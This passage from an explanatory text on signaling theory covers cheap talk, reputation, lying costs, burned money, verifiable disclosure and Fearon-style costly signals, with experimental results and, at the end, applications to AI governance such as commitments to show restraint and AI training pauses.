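If there is a second decision, and advisers still behave the same way in the first, an adviser who says "don't buy" proves that she is honest, while one who says "buy" loses reputation even if she turns out to be right. The investor's belief that she is honest falls from 50% to 47% if the asset does well, and to 9% if it does badly. An honest adviser with good news therefore has a reason to say "don't buy" anyway, so that the investor will trust her next time. With these numbers, she would lie if the second decision mattered about 14 times as much as the first.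 That is a lot for one later decision, but less for all the later decisions in a long career.

Morris proves that if honest advisers care enough about their reputation, advice conveys no information. As they avoid saying "buy", the word becomes stronger evidence of bias, which gives them more reason to avoid it. Eventually biased advisers gain nothing by saying it either. A stronger wish to stand out from the bad type would make separation easier in a model like Spence's, but here it prevents communication, because an honest adviser can stand out only by hiding part of what she knows.

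Using past advice can still help the investor, because it helps to identify biased advisers and concern for reputation makes them less extreme. Morris finds that either benefit may or may not outweigh the lost honesty, depending on the model's parameters. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts may even take the unpopular position to improve their reputation. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on which statement the listener associates with bias. If officials regard alarm as a sales technique, a lab that is sincerely worried has a reason to play down its worries.

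### Comparing several senders

The limits on a single adviser can disappear when there are two. Suppose both have a bias of 0.05 and report the threat separately, and the president acts on the lower number. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the president ignores the higher report. Understating would move spending away from what both advisers want. Both can therefore tell the truth, and the president learns the exact threat. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan worked out when two biased experts reveal everything, which requires that their biases not be too large.

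But the advisers could agree to add 0.05 to the true number. Each would then get exactly the spending he wanted, so neither would have reason to break the agreement. A president who kept trusting the lower report would overspend every time. Two matching reports are much weaker evidence if the senders share a bias and can coordinate.

Advisers with opposite biases are less likely to collude, but when their reports conflict, the president cannot tell who lied. Suppose one adviser wants to spend 0.05 more than the president does and the other 0.05 less. If the first reports a threat of 0.50 and the second reports 0.42, either the threat is 0.42 and the first exaggerated it, or it is 0.50 and the second understated it. To deter both lies, the president has to spend at most 0.40 or at least 0.52, as if she believed both reports were wrong. Marco Battaglini showed that with opposing biases, full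 honesty about a single number depends on implausible beliefs of this kind.

He also showed that a receiver can learn the truth from two biased experts when the question has more than one dimension. Suppose a minister sets budgets for roads and schools. One expert wants more spent on roads than the minister does, and the other wants more spent on schools. The minister can ask the first expert only about schools and the second only about roads. Neither can gain by lying, however strong their biases. If an expert wanted more for both in equal measure, the minister could ask how much more one needs than the other. In general, each expert agrees with the receiver on some question, and two experts with different biases can together give the receiver the full answer.

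Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested this in a simple setting with two dimensions and two possible values on each. Receivers generally identified the true state more often with two senders than with one. They did much better still when each sender could speak only about the dimension on which that sender and the receiver agreed, although in theory this restriction should not matter.

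Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson ran a similar test with many more possible states. Senders told the truth reasonably often when the shared interest lay along one of the two dimensions the experiment presented. When it lay along a combination of the two, they exaggerated in the direction they preferred. Battaglini's method therefore seems to work best when someone has already identified which question to ask each expert.

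Adding a second sender does not always help. In an experiment by William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon, two senders reported on a number between −100 and 100, and the receiver did not know their biases. Receivers did well by averaging the two reports, but the senders exaggerated more and more as the game went on, and communication broke down.

A single sender can also become more credible by speaking to two audiences at once. Suppose a manufacturer gets a subsidy worth 2 if the government believes that its product is dangerous. If customers believe it, the manufacturer loses sales worth 3 if the product is really safe, but only 1 if it is dangerous, because many customers would have left anyway. In private it would always tell the government "dangerous" and always tell customers "safe", so neither should listen. But a public warning gains the manufacturer 2 − 1 = 1 if the product is dangerous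 and loses it 3 − 2 = 1 if the product is safe, so it gives the warning only when the product is dangerous. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons called this effect *mutual discipline*. They also found cases where adding a second audience ruins honest communication with the first. Battaglini and Uliana Makarov observed both effects in the laboratory.

### How honest people are in experiments

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's predictions, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and told the receiver what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, and senders earned most if the receiver chose a number higher by a fixed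 bias, which everyone knew. No two people played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

The table compares the correlations that the most informative equilibrium predicts with those that Cai and Wang found. A correlation of 1 means one number perfectly tracks the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted, actual | Message and choice: predicted, actual | Secret number and choice: predicted, actual |
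|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Talk became less informative as the bias grew, which is the model's main prediction. But at every bias above 0.5, senders were more truthful and receivers relied more on messages than the model predicts. With a bias of 4, receivers should in theory ignore the messages and choose 5, but their choices followed the messages fairly closely.

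Receivers did not benefit from this trust. At a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average but could have expected 71.6 by always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. The messages contained information, but receivers took them too literally. For example, when the message was 5, the secret number averaged only 3.25.

Cai and Wang explain this by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. A slightly more strategic sender expects to be believed and asks for the number they want. A slightly more strategic receiver expects this and subtracts the bias, and so on. About three quarters of the participants fit one of these types. The truthful and trusting ones create the extra communication. In random pairings their gains and losses largely cancel out, so the average payoff for senders and receivers together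 was close to the prediction.

Other experiments in Blume, Lai and Lim's survey show the same pattern. Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz set up a market in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not. Letting sellers talk led to more trade, but mainly because gullible buyers paid too much. Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer tracked eye movements and pupil size during a game like Cai and Wang's and found that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort.

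Uri Gneezy designed an experiment to separate a dislike of lying from concern for the other person. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) analyzes it in detail. Senders knew what two options would pay and sent a message claiming that one of them would earn the receiver more. The receiver then chose an option without ever learning the payoffs. In a comparison group, people picked an option directly, and their choice took effect 80% of the time, about as often as receivers followed the sender's advice.

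| What lying gains the sender | What it costs the receiver | Senders who lied | People who chose the same selfish option directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

In each case, far fewer people were willing to lie to get the money than to choose it directly. Lying also became more common as the liar's gain grew and less common as the receiver's loss grew, so a fixed dislike of lying cannot explain all the results. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that people feel guilty to the extent that they let others down. On this account, a lie that costs the receiver $10 feels worse than one that costs $1, but less than ten times as bad.

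People may also tell the truth for strategic reasons. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared people's honesty in games where it could influence an opponent and games where it could not. In the strategic games, the vast majority of truthful messages were also the best choice given what the senders believed about their opponents.

Either explanation makes it risky to expect the same honesty outside the laboratory. Cai and Wang saw no clear change over 31 rounds. In the 40-round experiment by Blume and his colleagues, however, some senders occasionally gave advice that helped the receiver at their own expense early on, but almost all of them had stopped by the end. Companies and governments have had much longer to learn, and more is at stake. Guilt also depends on what the listener expects. Battigalli and colleagues cite a professional poker player who says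 he never lies outside the game but readily lies about the hand he has just played. His opponents expect it, so he lets nobody down. If officials expect companies to exaggerate, executives may feel just as little guilt about doing so.

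## Lying costs, burned money and evidence that can be checked

Many people in these experiments behaved as if lying had a cost. Lying often does have a cost outside the laboratory, because an auditor may catch a false report and making one convincing takes work. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a sales agent who forecasts next year's demand and wants a slightly lower sales target than the manager would set. To understate demand, the agent has to change every relevant figure and keep the report consistent, which takes longer for a bigger lie. The report is not cheap talk, because lying in it takes this extra effort. It also differs from Spence's schooling, because a truthful report takes no extra effort.

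### Why claims become inflated

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds this kind of cost to the model of the adviser and the president. An adviser who sees a threat of *t*, claims that it is *m* and gets spending of *y* now loses

(*y* − *t* − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − *t*)²

where *k* measures how much lying costs. Take a bias of 0.25, at which free talk conveys nothing, and a *k* of 1.

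If the president believed every claim, the adviser would exaggerate, because a small lie costs him almost nothing and brings spending closer to what he wants. She expects this, and because she can't tell honest claims from exaggerated ones, she discounts them all. In equilibrium, an adviser who sees a threat of 0.2 claims 0.40, and the president correctly concludes that it is 0.2. If he claimed 0.2, she would think he had seen 0.06. He therefore bears the cost of lying even though he doesn't mislead her, much as Spence's able workers pay for useless schooling.

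To keep advisers apart, claims have to rise fast enough with the threat that nobody gains by passing for someone who saw a slightly greater one. Seeming slightly higher is worth 2*b* per unit to the adviser, and raising his claim costs him 2*k*(*m* − *t*) per unit. Balancing the two gives

rise in *m* per unit of *t* = *b* ÷ [*k*(*m* − *t*)]

Near the bottom of the scale, a little exaggeration has almost no lying cost, so claims rise steeply. Further up, the exaggeration settles at just under *b*/*k* (0.25 here). Claims are therefore more inflated when the bias is stronger or lying is less costly.

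But the scale stops at 1, and an adviser who sees 0.75 would have to claim about 1 to set himself apart, leaving no higher claim for anyone who sees more. Separation actually ends earlier, at 0.66. An adviser who sees 0.66 does equally well by claiming 0.90, which gets spending of 0.66, or by claiming 1 along with everyone above him, which gets spending of 0.83 but carries a higher lying cost. Kartik proves that, if the most extreme type's lying cost is lowest when he tells the truth, raising the lying cost can shrink this group at the top but never eliminate it. On a scale with no upper limit, full separation is possible even when lying costs are very small.

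| Lying cost *k* | Claim by an adviser who sees 0.2 | Threats the president learns exactly | Spending after a claim of 1 | Share of the president's expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | below 0.28 | 0.64 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.40 | below 0.66 | 0.83 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.26 | below 0.90 | 0.95 | 99.9% |

The pattern reverses for a firm that wants to seem safe. With the same bias and a *k* of 1, every firm whose danger is below 0.34 claims to be perfectly safe. More dangerous firms also understate their danger, but the government can work out the exact level from their claims.

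A lying cost can arise without penalties or effort if there is some chance *q* that the listener is credulous, meaning they take every claim literally. Exaggeration then risks pushing a credulous listener further than the sender wants, which works like a lying cost of *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*). A one-in-five chance gives a *k* of 0.25. This cost is lowest for the claim that leads a credulous listener to do what the sender wants, rather than for the truth. The trusting participants in Cai and Wang's experiment may have restrained the liars in this way.

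Even a very small lying cost helps with a problem that cheap talk left open, the equilibrium in which the president ignores every report. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and lying costs almost nothing. If she ignored reports, every adviser might send the most alarming one, whatever he had seen. A mild report would then surprise her, and she should attribute it to the adviser who saw no threat, because he reduces his lying cost the most by sending it instead of the alarming one. He would rather be identified than ignored, as in the rule that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed, so he sends the mild report and the equilibrium fails.

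Kartik also warns that identical reports don't necessarily mean little information gets through. When the bias is small enough, senders who all file the top report can still use cheap talk to reveal which group they belong to. If every analyst at a brokerage rates a stock "buy", clients may learn more from how each analyst sounds on the phone than from the rating.

### Destroying value in plain sight

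In Austen-Smith and Banks's *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2000), the sender can talk at no cost and also burn money in front of the receiver. Burning a given sum costs every sender the same, as in the shampoo campaign. The receiver can still tell senders apart by how much they burn, because an adviser who sees a greater threat wants more spending and will burn more to get it.

Suppose the president takes an adviser who burns 2*bs* to have seen a threat of *s*. If he actually saw *t*, his total loss is

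(*s* − *t* − *b*)² + 2*bs* = *b*² + 2*bt* + (*s* − *t*)²

Only the last term depends on what the adviser claims, and it is smallest when he tells the truth. Every adviser therefore burns 2*bt*, and the president learns the exact threat, however large the adviser's bias.

With a bias of 0.25, the adviser burns 0.5 for the worst threat and 0.25 on average. If the president learned nothing and always spent 0.5, her expected loss would be 0.083, so the adviser burns, on average, three times what the information is worth to her. More accurate spending is also worth 0.083 to him on average, so before he sees the threat, he would rather that she ignored him.

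Combining words and money is cheaper. With a bias of 0.05, the adviser can keep using words for "low" and "medium" threats and burn money only for threats above 0.47, where he would otherwise say "high". The amount he burns rises from 0.044 at that point to 0.098 for the worst threat. The president then learns the exact level of every serious threat, and communication removes 96% of her expected loss instead of 81%. The adviser burns 0.038 on average for an improvement worth 0.013 to him. But once she expects him to burn money, he can't stop, because she would read a serious warning without it as "medium".

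Kartik (2006), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem, which holds in the standard example used here but not in general. He confirmed that the sender can always reveal everything by burning money. But except in knife-edge cases, cheap talk can influence the receiver alongside burned money only if it could also do so alone. In the standard example, this means that when the sender's bias is above 0.25, only burned money can influence the receiver. Kartik also proved that if the sender can burn only a little, the possible outcomes are close to those of cheap talk alone.

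A sacrifice does not always signal a serious threat, either. *Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) describes an equilibrium on a scale from 0 to 10 with a bias of 0.5. Senders above 5 burn 2.25, those between 1 and 5 burn nothing, and those below 1 burn 1.25. The lowest senders burn money because burning nothing would lead the receiver to choose 3, far more than they want. A receiver who saw only that the sender had burned money could not tell senders above 5 from those below 1.

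De Haan and colleagues also tested how people combine messages with burned money, with 220 participants in Amsterdam. Senders saw a number from 0 to 10, then sent a message and chose how much money to burn. Depending on the session, they wanted the receiver's choice to be 1, 2 or 4 above the true number, a gap called the bias. Senders relied mostly on messages rather than burning money. They exaggerated and receivers discounted what they said, as in Kartik's lying-cost model, which fitted the data better than the alternatives. The estimated lying cost was 0.23 at a bias of 1 and about 0.15 at the larger biases.

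Senders burned money mainly when the number was high and the bias was large, where they had no room left to exaggerate and their messages had less influence. The correlation between messages and receivers' choices fell from 0.94 at a bias of 1 to 0.45 at a bias of 4. Senders who burned money exaggerated less, and receivers discounted their messages less, although the amounts burned were far below what full separation requires. In extra sessions, participants could communicate only by burning money for the first 20 rounds. They learned to do so but largely stopped once they were allowed to talk, so unfamiliarity with burning money does not explain why senders burned so little.

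### Why silence can reveal the worst

When lying costs are high enough, nobody lies, but a sender may still keep quiet. Economists use the term *hard evidence* for information that a sender can withhold but not fake. In 1981, Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) and Sanford Grossman each argued that withholding it achieves nothing, because receivers will assume the sender is hiding something bad.

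Suppose firms have each put a product through a safety test, with scores from 1 to 5 equally common. A firm can publish its score or withhold it, but cannot change it. Customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If no firm published, each would get 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The remaining firms would then average 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so firms with a 2 would also publish. Only firms with a 1 would have nothing to gain from publishing, and customers would pay 1 for the product of any firm that stayed silent. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

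Vague statements do not help a firm either. If it proves only that its score is at least 3, customers should assume that the score is 3, since a firm with a 4 would have proved that it had a 4.

Kartik shows that unraveling and babbling can be opposite extremes of one model. In it, senders can stay silent at no cost and always want to be seen as the highest type possible. Receivers treat silence as the worst case whatever the cost of lying. When lying is nearly costless, every sender claims to be the best and receivers learn nothing. As lying becomes prohibitively costly, claims approach the truth. Suspicion of silence is therefore not enough to make senders informative, because their claims must also be hard to fake.

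### When silence is safe

Unraveling depends on customers knowing that every firm has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would change the share price but not the firm's earnings. His explanation was that investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager who has one can prove it by releasing it, but a manager without one usually can't prove that.

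Suppose only 50 of the 100 firms have run the test, and nobody outside can tell which. Ten of these firms have each score. If those with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, 70 firms are silent: the 50 without a test, which are worth 3 on average, and the 20 with bad results. The average silent firm is then worth

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 70 = 2.57

A firm with a result of 3 still publishes, while firms with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent. Because they stay silent, firms with no evidence get 2.57 instead of 3. If 90 of the 100 firms had run the test, a silent firm would get only 1.71, so firms with a 2 would publish. Firms with a 1 would still stay silent, and no one could tell them apart from the ten untested firms.

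Receivers can therefore get more disclosure by finding out who has evidence, even without seeing what it shows. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms reveal worse news when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received any news. In the example with 50 tested firms, suppose customers had a 60% chance of discovering that a silent firm had run the test. A firm with a 2 could then expect 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.57 = 1.93 from staying silent, which is less than 2, so it would publish.

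Disclosure may also be costly. Suppose all 100 firms have run the test and publishing costs 0.6, perhaps because the results would help competitors. A firm with a 2 would keep 1.4 after publishing, less than the 1.5 it gets by hiding among firms with a 1 or a 2. It stays silent because of the cost, whereas Dye's firms stay silent because investors can't tell whether they have results. Changes that increase disclosure in one case may reduce it in the other. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that when disclosure is costly, managers disclose more often in a more liquid stock market. When investors doubt whether the manager has information, greater liquidity can have the opposite effect.

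As with cheap talk, receivers also need to know which way the sender is biased. An official who doesn't know whether a silent firm wants lax or strict rules can't tell whether the firm is hiding an alarming result or a reassuring one.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Even when all these conditions hold, receivers may fail to draw the inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable, whereas unraveling would have led nearly all of them to disclose.

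The researchers also asked participants what they believed, and the answers help explain the failure. Senders who expected receivers to judge silence leniently withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders could get away with withholding bad news.

In the example with 100 tested firms, suppose customers paid 2.5 for a product from a firm that didn't publish its test result. Firms with a 2 would then choose not to publish, and customers would pay 2.5 for products worth 1.5 on average. Good firms would still publish, so customers might think the system was working.

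Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who repeatedly find out what senders withheld can presumably learn to distrust silence, but an official who judges a few companies over several years gets much less practice.

### Sacrifice compared with evidence

The table compares the four devices for an adviser with a bias of 0.25. Without information, the president's expected loss is 0.083.

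| Device | Share of the president's expected loss removed | Adviser's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free talk | 0% | 0 |
| Claims with a lying cost of 1 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Burned money | 100% | 0.25 |
| Evidence that she knows he has | 100% | the cost of showing it |

Evidence is clearly the best of the three if it exists and is easy to show. The president also needs to know less about the adviser's motives. With burned money, she has to know the size of his bias, because an adviser who burns 0.3 has seen a threat of 0.6 if his bias is 0.25, but only 0.3 if it is 0.5. With lying costs, she has to know how much lying hurts him, because an adviser who claims 0.71 saw 0.20 if *k* is 0.25, but 0.47 if *k* is 1. To interpret his silence about hard evidence, all she needs to know about his motives is which way he leans, but she also has to know that he has the evidence and be able to check it.

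Many private facts leave a record that someone can check. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) assumes that managers can make verifiable announcements, on the grounds that they learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. A test result or a working attack on a cipher can also be checked. But an engineer's judgment that a problem is harder than it looks may leave no such record, and the strength of a company's wish to avoid a disaster leaves none. A sacrifice may be the only credible signal of such things. It may also be better than showing evidence if doing so would cause harm, for instance by teaching others how to attack the cipher.

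A sender can also use evidence to reduce how much money he has to burn. If documents prove that the threat is between 0.6 and 0.7, the adviser has to burn money only to show where it lies within that range. With a bias of 0.25, the most he would have to burn falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

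## When a signal's cost is paid and whether it can be recovered

An adviser who burns money loses it at once, whatever happens next. Other signals cost the sender something only if it later breaks a commitment. Fearon (1997) called the first kind *sinking costs* and the second *tying hands* in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A government that wants to deter an attack sinks costs when it pays for a military exercise. It ties its hands when its leader publicly vows to fight, because voters may punish a leader who then backs down. Political scientists call this punishment *audience costs*.

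### How a state can prove that it would fight

A numerical version of the game that Sawada and colleagues analyze shows how each method works. A state holds territory worth 10 to it if it is resolved and 2 if it is not. If a challenger attacks, the state can give up the territory and get 0, or fight a war that it wins half the time and that costs it 4. Fighting is therefore worth 10/2 − 4 = 1 to a resolved state and 2/2 − 4 = −3 to an unresolved one, so only the resolved state fights. Every challenger attacks a state it knows is unresolved, and half would attack even a state that was sure to fight.

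If an unresolved state convinces challengers that it is resolved, its payoff rises from 0 to 1, because it then keeps the territory half the time. A resolved state that convinces them raises its payoff from 1 to 5.5, the average of 10 and 1. As with the shampoo campaign, the sunk cost is the same for both but the resolved state gains more, so a cost between 1 and 4.5 separates them.

The state could instead make a vow that costs it 2 if it gives in to an attack. A resolved state never incurs this cost, because it would fight anyway. An unresolved state that copied the vow would keep territory worth 2 half the time and lose 2 the other half, so it would gain nothing. The vow separates the types just as a sunk cost of 1 does, but leaves the resolved state with 5.5 instead of 4.5. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and that they never bluff in equilibrium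 with either signal.

But tied hands can cause wars. Suppose that 80% of challengers would stay away from a state that was sure to fight, and that giving in after a vow has a payoff below −3. An unresolved state that has made the vow would then rather fight than give in. It makes the vow because its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, compared with 0 without a vow. Challengers can no longer tell the types apart, but they don't need to, because both would fight. When deterrence fails, the unresolved state fights a war that it would have avoided by giving in if it had made no vow.

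A vow that is too weak causes a different problem. In the earlier case where only half of the challengers can be deterred, unresolved states gain by bluffing if breaking the vow costs at most 1. If these states are common enough, they bluff until the vow deters only a third of challengers, at which point they no longer gain by bluffing. A resolved state is then left with 4, less than it would have kept by sinking a cost of 1.

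Sawada and colleagues see fairly thin evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to bind a state. In the *Introduction* to a book on American security commitments, Reiter (2025) argues that leaders tend to avoid tying their hands because they value flexibility.

Few real signals only sink costs or only tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops sinks costs and also ties hands by making victory more likely if war comes. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium.

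### Installments and refunds

Fearon's sunk costs come now, whatever the sender does later, while his tied-hands costs come later and depend on what the sender does. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separates the timing of a cost from whether it depends on the sender's later actions, which adds two more kinds of cost.

| | Cost does not depend on what the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
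|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | sunk costs | reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | installment costs | tied-hands costs |

An American nuclear base in an allied country involves both costs in the first column. Building it is a sunk cost, and running it is an *installment cost*, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. A *reducible cost* is one that the sender pays up front but can later offset by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive but make a war less costly for the government that built them, so a government that intends to fight recovers some of what it spent.

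In the example where half of the challengers attack anyway, each kind of cost can be set just high enough to deter an unresolved state from copying the signal.

| Kind of cost | Terms | Average cost to an unresolved state that copies | Average cost to a resolved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 1 now | 1 | 1 |
| Installment | 1 in total, later | 1 | 1 |
| Reducible | 1 now, recovered by fighting | 1 | 0.5 |
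| Tied hands | 2 on giving in | 1 | 0 |

All four signals deter imitation equally well, but they cost the honest sender very different amounts. The cost of a reducible signal falls to 0.5 because the resolved state has to fight half the time, and when it fights, it recovers what it paid.

The table assumes that the state will pay every installment. Suppose it announces four yearly payments of 0.5, and challengers decide whether to attack after the first. If nothing forces further payments, a state that lacks resolve can pay 0.5, gain 1 by deterring the challengers, and then stop paying. Quek therefore distinguishes installments that the sender cannot escape, such as the upkeep of a base that would cost more to dismantle than to run, from those that it can stop paying. To make the second kind credible, the sender may need to tie its hands. Receivers may also discount a cost simply because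 it is far in the future.

President Kennedy used several kinds of costly signal in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The naval blockade of Cuba was an installment cost, since he warned Americans to expect months of sacrifice. Evacuating the families of personnel at the American base at Guantánamo was a reducible cost, because it lessened the harm a war would do. Shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he received intelligence that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, which Quek also counts as a reducible cost. But Khrushchev also learned around then that American forces had gone on higher alert and that an invasion might be imminent, so we can't tell how much the hospital orders influenced him.

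### How people read the four kinds of cost

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. They all read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each participant saw only one kind of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Those in the tied-hands experiment, for example, learned how costly it would be for X not to carry out its threat. All participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

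| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from no cost to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

A high cost made the threat more believable in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, which tested installments, a high cost differed significantly from a low cost but not from no cost. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. In the other three experiments, it lowered the average score slightly, but not significantly. This pattern seems consistent with Fearon's earlier suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

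The costless threat was the same in all four experiments, yet its score in the first column ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, which shows how much the wording matters. It would therefore be unwise to compare how believable the four kinds of signal were overall, and the changes within each experiment are more informative. Even the large effect of reducible costs may be partly due to the description, which told participants outright that X would get its money back by carrying out the threat.

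Participants also had nothing at stake. In experiments Quek published in 2016, people played a signaling game for money. Senders were more likely to sink costs when they were assigned high resolve, so the signal was informative, but receivers were no more likely to back down when they saw it. People may understand a costly signal when a researcher describes it and still fail to act on one.

Sunk costs and tied hands both made Israeli legislators think a country more resolved, as they did the general public. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports this result from a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The sample was 89 current and former members, 64% of whom had served on its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee (Kertzer, 2019, *Resolve in international politics*).

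But the politicians varied widely in how credible they found the signals. The differences followed their general views on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Two officials who see the same sacrifice may therefore draw different conclusions from it, and more experience may not bring them to agree. The study was a survey about the resolve of hypothetical countries, so it is only indirect evidence of how a minister would respond in a crisis.

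### Applying the four forms to AI

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test AI models. Licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs, long-term monitoring of the chips in data centers is an installment cost, and investment in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible cost. One of the report's three case studies is about how companies develop and release language models. The report also warns that companies may not see costs the way governments do, and that a signal can be costly by accident.

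This is a useful list of things that a government or company could do, but an action isn't informative just because it fits a category. A testing facility may be worth building for careless developers as well as careful ones, because it also helps improve products. CSET's general definition is also a little confusing, because it describes costly signals as ones whose sender loses something by backing down, which fits tied hands but not sunk costs or installments.

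Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, added payoffs and found that some of the four do not work for proving restraint. They consider a United States that is about to develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival might start a war to prevent this, so the United States would like to prove that it would not abuse its advantage, whereas Fearon's state had to prove that it would fight.

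The state is either restrained, and gains nothing from abusing the advantage, or aggressive, and gains *V*. It first sends a signal of size *m*. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*. If there is no war, the state acquires the advantage and decides whether to abuse it. Abuse costs the rival *L*, which is greater than *c*. The table shows the payoffs for an aggressive state. For a restrained state, *V* is replaced by 0.

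| Kind of cost | Preventive war | No war, advantage abused | No war, advantage not abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Tied hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

Suppose war costs 2, abusing the advantage is worth 5 to an aggressive state, and abuse costs the rival 10. A restrained state would pay a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 7, because it would also gain 5 from abusing its advantage. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Paying in installments fails for the same reason. Here the worse type gains more from being believed, which is the reverse of Fearon's case.

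Tied hands and reducible costs can make a commitment credible without revealing the state's type. If abusing the advantage brings a penalty of at least 5, even an aggressive state prefers to keep its word. Both types make the commitment, so the rival learns nothing about the state's intentions. The rival can still refrain from war, because those intentions no longer affect what the state will do.

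Patell and Guest find that the types separate only if the aggressive state dislikes leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it dislikes war, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. With these numbers, a penalty of 7 or more then makes it refuse the commitment. The refusal reveals that the state is aggressive, and the rival attacks, starting the war that the signal was supposed to prevent.

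In practice, it is hard to find a large enough penalty. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with an overwhelming advantage may no longer care what other countries think. Patell and Guest therefore prefer penalties that do not rely on anyone's disapproval, such as assets held in escrow that the state would lose if it broke its commitment. Another option is automatic penalties, which they compare to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But if powerful AI made a country vastly richer, a sum that seems enormous today might not deter it, and nobody has shown that a large enough penalty exists.

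They also worry that a restrained state could become aggressive before it acquires the advantage, for instance after an election. They calculate that the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of this is above *c*/*L*, which is 20% here. But this assumes that the newly aggressive state would break its commitment. A change of leaders makes no difference if the penalty still exceeds what the state could gain. The risk comes from new leaders who want the advantage so much that the old penalty no longer deters them, or who can find a way to avoid the penalty.

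Another approach would be to make abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities. The United States would then have to prove that it had no secret systems elsewhere, which might require intrusive inspections of its data centers.

The problem gets easier if the rival is unsure that the danger is real. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 60% chance that it would abuse it. The chance of all three is 15%, below the 20% at which war becomes worthwhile. Even a modest commitment could then keep a nervous rival below the threshold. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty more realistic than their hardest case, and they present restraint as one strategy to weigh against others.

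### What kind of cost a pause is

An AI company that pauses training keeps selling its existing products, so it may lose little revenue at first. The losses grow as rivals release better models and customers leave. A pause is therefore mainly an installment cost, which the company can usually stop paying whenever it likes. Some of the cost may be sunk, such as rent on idle chips or the loss of researchers who quit.

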